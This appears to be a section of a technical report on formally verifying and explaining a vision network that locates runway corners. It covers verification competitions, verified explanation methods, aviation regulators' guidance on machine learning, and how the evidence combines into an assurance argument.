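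VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks in 2025. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, totalling 3,373 problems. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem to an average of 20 minutes.

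The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The 94% depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. A deliberately basic tool, which tries a quick attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the problems. The table shows results for several other benchmarks. Some of the time limits are averages.

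| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Problems | Settled by best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 62 | 100% |
| Image generator with distance estimate | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 21 | 95% |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 180 | 84% |
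| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 80% |

De Palma and colleagues explain that the difficulty of verification depends mainly on how many ReLUs can switch between on and off within the input set. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide, and a large network can be manageable if only five inputs vary. The biggest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 colour values, as many as the runway crop, but some of its properties let only one pixel change.

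The benchmark closest in type to the runway network uses vision transformers, which also divide an image into patches. Its designers limited them to two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and replaced the usual normalisation step.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10). One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier also proved that no such change could alter the answer. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

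If a property is proved for a network, it also holds for any network that computes the same function with different weights, whereas a weight metric such as a layer's α can differ between the two. One benchmark, ReLUSplitter, changes networks in ways that preserve their function but leave more ReLUs undecided. This can slow a verifier down or make it time out, but it doesn't change whether the property is true.

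### Specifications, neighbourhoods and arithmetic

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. The runway property at the start of this section compares the network's output on each altered image with its output on the original. If the network misplaces a corner by 50 pixels in the original image and makes the same mistake in every altered image, the property still holds. Engineers can replace c(x) with the true position of the corner, but they then need a label for every image they verify.

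Changes in the scene are harder to describe, because no formula for pixel values defines the set of all images of a runway in low sun. One workaround is to generate the images with a second network. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A generator turns these four numbers into a camera image, which a controller uses to steer. Verifiers can then cover whole ranges of positions, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, which may exclude wet tarmac, for example.

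The sets are also small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees either way. One proof then covers a range of 0.0005 degrees, so covering 6 degrees would take 12,000 proofs with everything else held fixed. The operational design domain of the runway network, however, allows the distance, the path angles and the roll to vary together.

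Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A program that adds 1 to this number and then subtracts 16,777,216 therefore outputs 0, although a proof over the real numbers would give 1. Rounding errors in actual networks are usually far smaller, but they can matter if an output is very close to its limit.

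Ladner and colleagues had to allow for rounding error when judging counterexamples. They ran each one in a fixed version of the software and accepted it in full only if it broke the property exactly. If the output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently on another system. One competitor, PyRAT, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Runway engineers could also leave a margin, such as proving a limit of 1.9 pixels when the requirement is 2, if they know the rounding error is smaller than 0.1.

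Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the tool with the most had 955. That tool had a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, so many of its 955 results were not false proofs. False proofs are harder to catch because they go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks therefore use problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that separate software can check.

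### Sets of inputs that fix the answer

Formal verification can address one weakness of attribution, which is that a high score does not show what the network will do if other inputs change. A verified explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer, however the other inputs vary within a stated range. It is minimal if removing any input from the set would allow the answer to change.

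In the two-cue network at (1, 1), let "runway" mean an output above 0.5, and let each cue vary from 0 to 1. If the stripes stay at 1, the output is 1 for every value of the edge lines, so the stripes alone are a verified explanation, and so are the edge lines alone. In the network that needs both cues, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), fixing the stripes at 1 is not enough, because the output falls to 0 when the edge lines disappear. The only verified explanation contains both cues. Integrated gradients and Shapley values from the baseline (0, 0) give each cue 0.5 in both networks, so they do not distinguish them.

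A verified explanation depends on the stated range as much as an attribution depends on its baseline. If each cue can fall by at most 0.4, fixing either cue in the network that needs both keeps the output at 0.6 or more. Each cue is then a verified explanation by itself, even though the network would fail if the other cue disappeared. In the network where one cue is enough, no change of this size affects the answer, so the minimal explanation is the empty set.

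*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes such sets with an ordinary verifier. The VeriX method goes through the inputs one at a time and checks whether the answer could change if the current input varied together with all those already found irrelevant. If the verifier proves that it could not, the input joins the irrelevant ones. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the input joins the explanation and stays fixed from then on. In the paper's illustration with nine inputs, the explanation consists of inputs 4, 5 and 8, each with a counterexample showing a changed answer.

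The order in which VeriX processes the inputs affects the result. In the two-cue network, if the stripes came first, VeriX would free them, be unable to free the edge lines as well, and return only the edge lines. In the reverse order it would return only the stripes. Both explanations are correct, but a reader who saw just one might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the other cue. Wu and colleagues choose the order by testing how sensitive the output is to each input, which tends to give smaller explanations, but not necessarily the smallest.

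Verified explanations can also include parts of an image that look empty. For a handwritten 2, VeriX marks some black background pixels as well as the white stroke, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A runway detector might similarly depend on the absence of markings that would suggest a taxiway.

VeriX also works for numerical outputs if the user states how much the output may change, which could be two pixels for the runway corners. The main obstacle is that VeriX calls the verifier once for each input. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 calls, or 256 if each patch counted as one input.

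### Larger networks and chosen alternatives

According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could compute minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their method, FaVeX, tests groups of inputs together, reuses case splits from one verifier call to the next, and looks for new counterexamples close to the most promising earlier input. It was up to 13 times faster than earlier approaches on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100.

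For larger networks, FaVeX can also use a new definition. Earlier methods keep an input fixed if the verifier runs out of time on it. Under the new definition, FaVeX labels the input "unknown" and lets it keep varying in later searches. With more inputs free to vary, counterexamples are easier to find. The table gives averages per image for networks with about 25,000 ReLUs (CNN-3) and 230,000 ReLUs (CNN-7). All the times are for FaVeX, so they show the effect of the new definition alone.

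| Network and data | Images | Time, earlier definition | Time, new definition | Inputs in new explanation | With a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 10 | 45 min | 10 min | 255 | 160 |
| CNN-3, photographs | 10 | 150 min | 19 min | 462 | 210 |
| CNN-7, digits | 3 | 239 min | 74 min | 457 | 207 |
| CNN-7, photographs | 3 | 425 min | 109 min | 733 | 467 |

Under the earlier definition, the verifier found no counterexamples in these tests, so it did not show that any input had to be in the explanation. The new explanations are almost the same size, but they distinguish inputs that have a counterexample from unknown ones. This distinction is useful, but the counterexamples may also change unknown inputs, so they do not prove that an input would still matter if all the unknown ones stayed fixed.

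The explanations are still very large. Those for CNN-7 on the digits contained 457 of 784 pixels on average, or 58% of the image. The results for this network cover only three images per data set, so they show that the method is feasible but are weak evidence of its typical performance.

Safety engineers may care more about one dangerous mistake than about all possible mistakes. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a speed limit of 60. The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by the gradient of that class's score, then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε without the dangerous class scoring higher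 than the original one.

ViTaX's guarantee lets the chosen inputs vary and fixes the rest, the reverse of VeriX. ViTaX can use a binary search because if a set of pixels can safely change, so can any subset of it. About ten verifier calls are enough for 784 pixels. On average, ViTaX took 12 seconds on handwritten digits, compared with 700 for VeriX, and 47 seconds on traffic signs, compared with 1,536.

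Wang and colleagues present these as speed-ups of 59 and 33 times, but ViTaX proves less than VeriX. In their evaluation, its proof rules out only a change to the named class, so the answer could still change to a third one. They also misleadingly count ViTaX's smaller sets (31 inputs against 765 on traffic signs) as an advantage. A smaller set is better for VeriX because it contains the inputs that are enough to fix the answer, but ViTaX's set contains inputs that can change safely, so a larger one is a stronger guarantee.

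The experiments also covered networks with up to about 694,000 parameters, taking under 70 seconds per image. These tests used a method based on conformal prediction, which gives probabilistic guarantees, so an assurance case should present the results as statistical evidence, not as proofs.

### Certified bounds on Shapley values

*Verified SHAP* uses bound propagation for a different purpose, to enclose the exact Shapley values between a lower and an upper limit. The method groups the sets of other features over which the Shapley formula averages, bounds the feature's contribution within each group, and adds up the bounds with the right weights. It then splits groups further by whether they contain a particular feature. If a group fixes the presence or absence of s features, r of them present, its weight is

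1 / [(s + 1) C(s, r)],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s.

In the two-cue network with the baseline (0, 0), the stripes contribute 1 if the edge lines are absent and 0 if they are present. Before any split, the method bounds the contribution, and therefore the Shapley value, between 0 and 1. Splitting on the edge lines gives two groups, each with weight ½, whose contributions are exactly 1 and 0, so the Shapley value is 0.5.

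The gain comes from not having to split groups in which the contribution is constant. For a digit classifier and an image divided into 64 squares, there are more than 10¹⁹ sets, but the method computed all the exact values in 34 seconds. The table gives median times on data sets with different numbers of features. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the limits is off by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second time limit.

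| Data set | Features | Enumeration of all sets | Verified, within 10% | Verified, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – |

Enumeration is faster than the new method for up to 20 features. Beyond that, the time depends on the network and data as well as the number of features. The new method could not find tight bounds for three data sets, even though each had fewer than 60 features. On one data set, a ReLU network took 25 seconds and a network with tanh, a smooth activation function, took 670 seconds.

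A single run of Kernel SHAP is much quicker than Verified SHAP but gives no indication of its error. Repeating it 100 times to see how much the scores varied took 346 seconds on a mushroom data set, while Verified SHAP found the exact values in 25 seconds. Verified SHAP is therefore useful for checking faster methods on moderately sized problems, but it has not been shown to work on problems close to the size of the runway network's 256 patches.

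Certification removes the sampling error, but the scores are still hard to interpret. Even exact values do not distinguish a network that needs only one of two cues from one that needs both, and they depend on the baseline or background data.

### True proofs about poorly trained networks

None of these proofs shows that a network's reason for its answer is sound. Suppose a runway detector depends on a building beside the runway. A verifier could prove that small changes to the pixels never alter the detector's answer, because the building stays visible. A verified explanation might consist of the patches that show the building, which would give engineers a good reason to investigate. But if the proof allowed the other pixels to change only slightly, the runway stayed visible throughout, so the proof would not show that the detector would still answer "runway" if the runway were absent. An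 explanation consisting of the threshold stripes would not rule out dependence on the building either, because another minimal explanation might consist of the building.

Robustness proofs and verified explanations do not show that a network generalises. A network that always answers "runway" is perfectly robust, and its minimal verified explanation is the empty set for every image. VeriX explains wrong and right answers in the same way. A network that has memorised its training images could be provably robust around each of them and still fail at a new airport.

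Engineers can instead verify the network around labelled test images and measure the share on which it is both correct and provably robust. This share is stricter than ordinary accuracy, but it is still a test result, so it depends on how well the test images represent real approaches.

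## What standards ask for and how the evidence combines

Proofs and test results help a developer gain approval only if they address what the regulator asks for. In aviation, EASA sets this out in Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), which covers machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist. Many of the paper's objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that EASA expects to accept.

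### Learning assurance

The data objectives come first. Developers must define the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges, have experts review it, and keep separate data sets for training, validation and testing. They must also show that the data are complete and representative. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. Dividing distance, lateral angle, vertical angle and roll into five intervals each gives the runway domain 625 cells, so the 47,472 test images of Valentin and colleagues would average 76 per cell. Adding ten combinations of light and runway surface would reduce the average to fewer than eight images per cell.

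Data are representative if their proportions match those in operation. Standard statistical tests can check this for simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness. EASA warns that such checks may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

Developers record the training loss curves, show that they can reproduce the result, and test whether small changes to the data or the starting weights alter it much. The finished network must not continue to learn in service. If developers change the data or the training because of poor test results, they may need a new test set.

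EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network could do on new data than on its training data. One classical bound is

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For a simple linear classifier, d is about the number of weights. Suppose d is 1,500, roughly the number of weights in the runway network's final layer, n is 50,000 and δ is 5%. The bound is then 0.36, so a network with no failures in training could still fail on 36% of new images. Reducing the bound to 1% would take nearly 190 million images, and the full network is far more flexible than its final layer. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. It points to bounds from a large separate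 test set instead, and the 3/n limit is one of these.

The remaining tests cover sensor noise throughout the domain, adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and deliberately misleading inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising here but "limited to local evaluations".

EASA also limits how critical the network may be. Aviation grades hardware and software items by the worst failure they could cause, with level A for catastrophic failures and B for hazardous ones. For now, EASA accepts networks trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and those trained without labels only at level D. It would therefore not accept a landing network that could cause a hazardous failure by itself.

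### Explanations for developers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. It separates the needs of pilots and other operators from those of people who build, approve or investigate the system.

| Audience | Main objectives | Methods or evidence mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and certification authorities | Link outputs to inputs; find remaining bias and unintended behaviour | Saliency maps, local approximations, pictures of a layer's filters |
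| Developers and operators' safety staff | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence in service | Domain limits, uncertainty estimates, recorded data |
| Accident investigators | Reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew | Recordings in crash-resistant memory |
| Pilots and other operators | Receive clear, relevant and timely explanations, and warnings of unsafe conditions | Training, explanations on request, a level of detail suited to the task |

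EASA does not require any particular attribution method. It describes the methods in the first row as illustrative and expects them to change with research. These methods cannot replace learning assurance, because EASA considers explainability impractical without confidence in the network's performance.

The objectives for operators depend on how much the system does. A system that only adds to the pilot's information needs no special explanations, only compliance with existing cockpit design rules. Once a system helps the pilot choose a decision or action, its developers have to decide what to explain, in how much detail and when. They also have to ensure that each explanation is valid, but Issue 02 gives no means of compliance for that objective. The experiments on attribution suggest it would be one of the hardest to meet.

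### Rules in preparation

EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers the same two levels of AI as Issue 02 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. It is a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to individual areas of aviation in a second proposal. The proposal was not yet law in September, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them.

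The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper dates from 3 June 2026, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. None of these additions applies to the runway network, so Issue 02 remains the more relevant text.

The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework because the UK's existing certification rules for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

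### ISO documents and the AI Act

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a technical specification on explainability for all industries. It describes the aims of developers, auditors, regulators and others, and lists methods that could serve those aims, including error analysis, local and global explanations of finished models, and models that people can understand directly. An annex covers concerns and limitations. The document helps a developer choose a method, but it does not provide a way to determine whether the result is good enough for a particular aircraft.

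ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It supplements the existing standards on faults and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough. Like EASA's guidance, it addresses data, testing and in-service monitoring, and it calls for an assurance argument that connects them.

The EU's AI Act is a law that applies across industries. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in transport among the high-risk uses. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article requires a saliency map, but the instructions for use must describe any features that help explain the output.

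These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. The amended start dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. But for aircraft, the duties take effect through aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them. The runway developers should therefore follow EASA's rulemaking rather than work to the Act's general dates.

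The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that government guidance on AI cannot yet meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It also calls for aligning general AI standards with those of each industry.

### No place reserved for weight spectra

EASA's objectives for training, model verification and explainability in Issue 02 do not name WeightWatcher, the tail exponent α or any other weight-spectrum diagnostic. The closest method in EASA's list is the visual check of filters. The section headings of ISO/IEC TS 6254 and Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act do not mention weight-spectrum diagnostics either.

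Developers could still submit α values as additional information about training, but these would not replace the loss curves or the test results. They also would not meet the objective for a generalisation bound, because no accepted formula converts α into a limit on the failure rate.

### An argument for the runway network

Suppose the top claim is that the network's corner estimates are accurate enough for advisory guidance throughout its domain. The table divides this claim into six smaller ones. The last column lists defeaters, which are findings that would undermine a claim even if all the reported evidence were genuine.

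| Claim | Main evidence | Supporting evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data cover the domain | Image counts for each combination of conditions, compared with records of real approaches | Expert review of the domain; checks on labels | A common condition with few or no images |
| Training is sound | Validation curves; similar errors after retraining from different starting weights | α and correlation traps, as warnings | Rising validation loss; large differences between retrained versions |
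| The failure rate is bounded | Failures counted on independent approaches in an unused test set | Calibration in each condition | Frames counted as independent; a test set used to choose the model |
| Behaviour is stable nearby | Noise and blur tests; searches for the worst small change | Proofs for small sets of images | A small, realistic change that moves a corner by more than two pixels |
| The system flags unfamiliar inputs | Detection and false-alarm rates on images from outside the domain | The check that all four corners fit one aircraft position | A kind of unfamiliar image that passes unnoticed |
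| No known spurious feature drives outputs | Edits that remove or move each suspected feature, with control edits | Attribution maps; planted shortcuts; a data audit | An edit that moves a corner although the runway stays the same |

For the fourth claim, proofs would be better evidence than tests if they covered large enough sets of images. Proofs are only supporting evidence here because current verifiers have handled much smaller vision transformers and small sets of images. The last claim includes the word "known" because no list of suspected features is complete.

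Some of these claims combine numerically. Suppose the network has no failures on 3,000 independent approaches inside the domain. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate there is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Suppose also that 1% of real approaches fall outside the domain, and that the monitor flags all 60 independent approaches of this kind in a trial. By the same rule, it misses at most 5% of such approaches, also with 95% confidence. Even if the network failed on every approach that the monitor missed, this would add at most 1% × 5% = 0.05%. Failures without a warning therefore occur on at most about 0.15% of all approaches. This combined limit has at least 90% confidence, because it requires both test limits to hold.

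This is far above one in a billion, so the argument can support advice to a pilot who has other instruments, but not automatic landing. The argument also depends on the first claim. If neither trial included wet runways, neither limit would apply to them. A single gap in the data can therefore defeat several claims, however many kinds of evidence the developers collect.

Neither α nor an attribution map contributes a number to this calculation. They are useful mainly for finding defeaters, such as a badly trained layer or a suspicious part of the image. According to EASA (2026), an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. By the same reasoning, developers can use an imperfect attribution method to choose which features to edit, because the edits test its suggestions.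 But if they submit maps that show nothing suspicious as proof that no fault exists, they need evidence that the method would have revealed one.

### Attributions that fall on the horizon

Now suppose the evidence conflicts. The network has no failures on its 3,000 test approaches, and α is between 2 and 6 in every layer that WeightWatcher can fit. But when the developers run integrated gradients on the positions of the two far corners, the highest scores form a band along the horizon.

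This is physically plausible. When the aircraft is 280 metres short of the threshold and about 30 metres up, the far end of a three-kilometre runway is only half a degree below the horizon, so a crop around the runway will probably show both. At airports on flat land, the horizon is a good indicator of where the far corners are. At an airport in front of hills, the visible skyline is higher, and a network that relied on it would place the corners too high. Testing only at airports on flat land would not reveal this error.

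The map could also be misleading, because a black baseline favours bright sky over dark ground. The developers should recompute the map with other baselines, which takes little time. If the band disappears, they have less reason for suspicion, but they still won't know whether the network uses the horizon.

The developers can settle that question by editing the background. They add hills behind the runway that raise the skyline by ten pixels, and leave the runway's pixels unchanged. The true corners don't move, so any movement in the estimates comes from the background. As a control, they change the same number of background pixels by a similar amount without moving the skyline. The results below are invented.

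| Edit | Average movement of far corners, network ignores the horizon | Average movement of far corners, network uses the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Skyline raised by ten pixels | 0.3 pixels | 6.0 pixels |
| Control change elsewhere in the background | 0.3 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

If the developers get the results in the right-hand column, the claim about spurious features fails. The test result is still valid for airports like those in the test set, but it does not support use at airports with hills behind the runway. The developers can exclude such airports from the domain, or retrain the network on more varied skylines and test it on new images. Either way, they should add evidence from real approaches to hilly airports, because the network may respond differently to artificial hills than to real ones.

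If no corner moves by more than two pixels on 300 independent approaches, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of larger movements in similar cases. The developers can then keep the claim and record both the suspicious map and the result of the edit.

The α values do not help in either case, because weight spectra do not separate sound reasons from spurious ones.

### Whether to require explanations at all

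The horizon example also supports requiring explanations. The test set had the same gap as the training data, so more testing on similar images would not have revealed the fault, and the map gave the developers a reason to make the edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on the horse pictures in much the same way. Explanations may also help accident investigators, who need to know why a particular output was wrong and can't learn that from an average failure rate. EASA lists both uses, finding bias and supporting investigations, among its reasons for wanting explainability.

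On the other hand, the network's safety depends on its behaviour, which developers can test directly. If every suspicious map needs an edit to confirm it, a regulator could require the edits and let developers decide how to find suspected faults. Requiring maps might even do harm, because developers could meet the requirement with a few hundred clean images that show nothing about rarer faults, and reviewers might trust the network more as a result. Maps can also raise false alarms, as some did in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

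The case for showing explanations to pilots during landing is even weaker. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft 280 metres from the runway threshold will reach it in four seconds. EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may have no benefit when time is critical. The National Academies add that safety-critical systems should generally demonstrate compliance before deployment and without relying on human intervention, whereas a saliency map in the cockpit would rely on the pilot to notice the network's mistake.

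There is a good case for requiring developers to search for spurious features, report how many planted faults their search finds, and test each suspected feature by changing the input. Attribution is a reasonable way to search, but the evidence does not justify requiring a particular kind of attribution map. For pilots, a prompt warning that the image is outside the domain or that the position estimate is too uncertain would be more useful than an attribution map.
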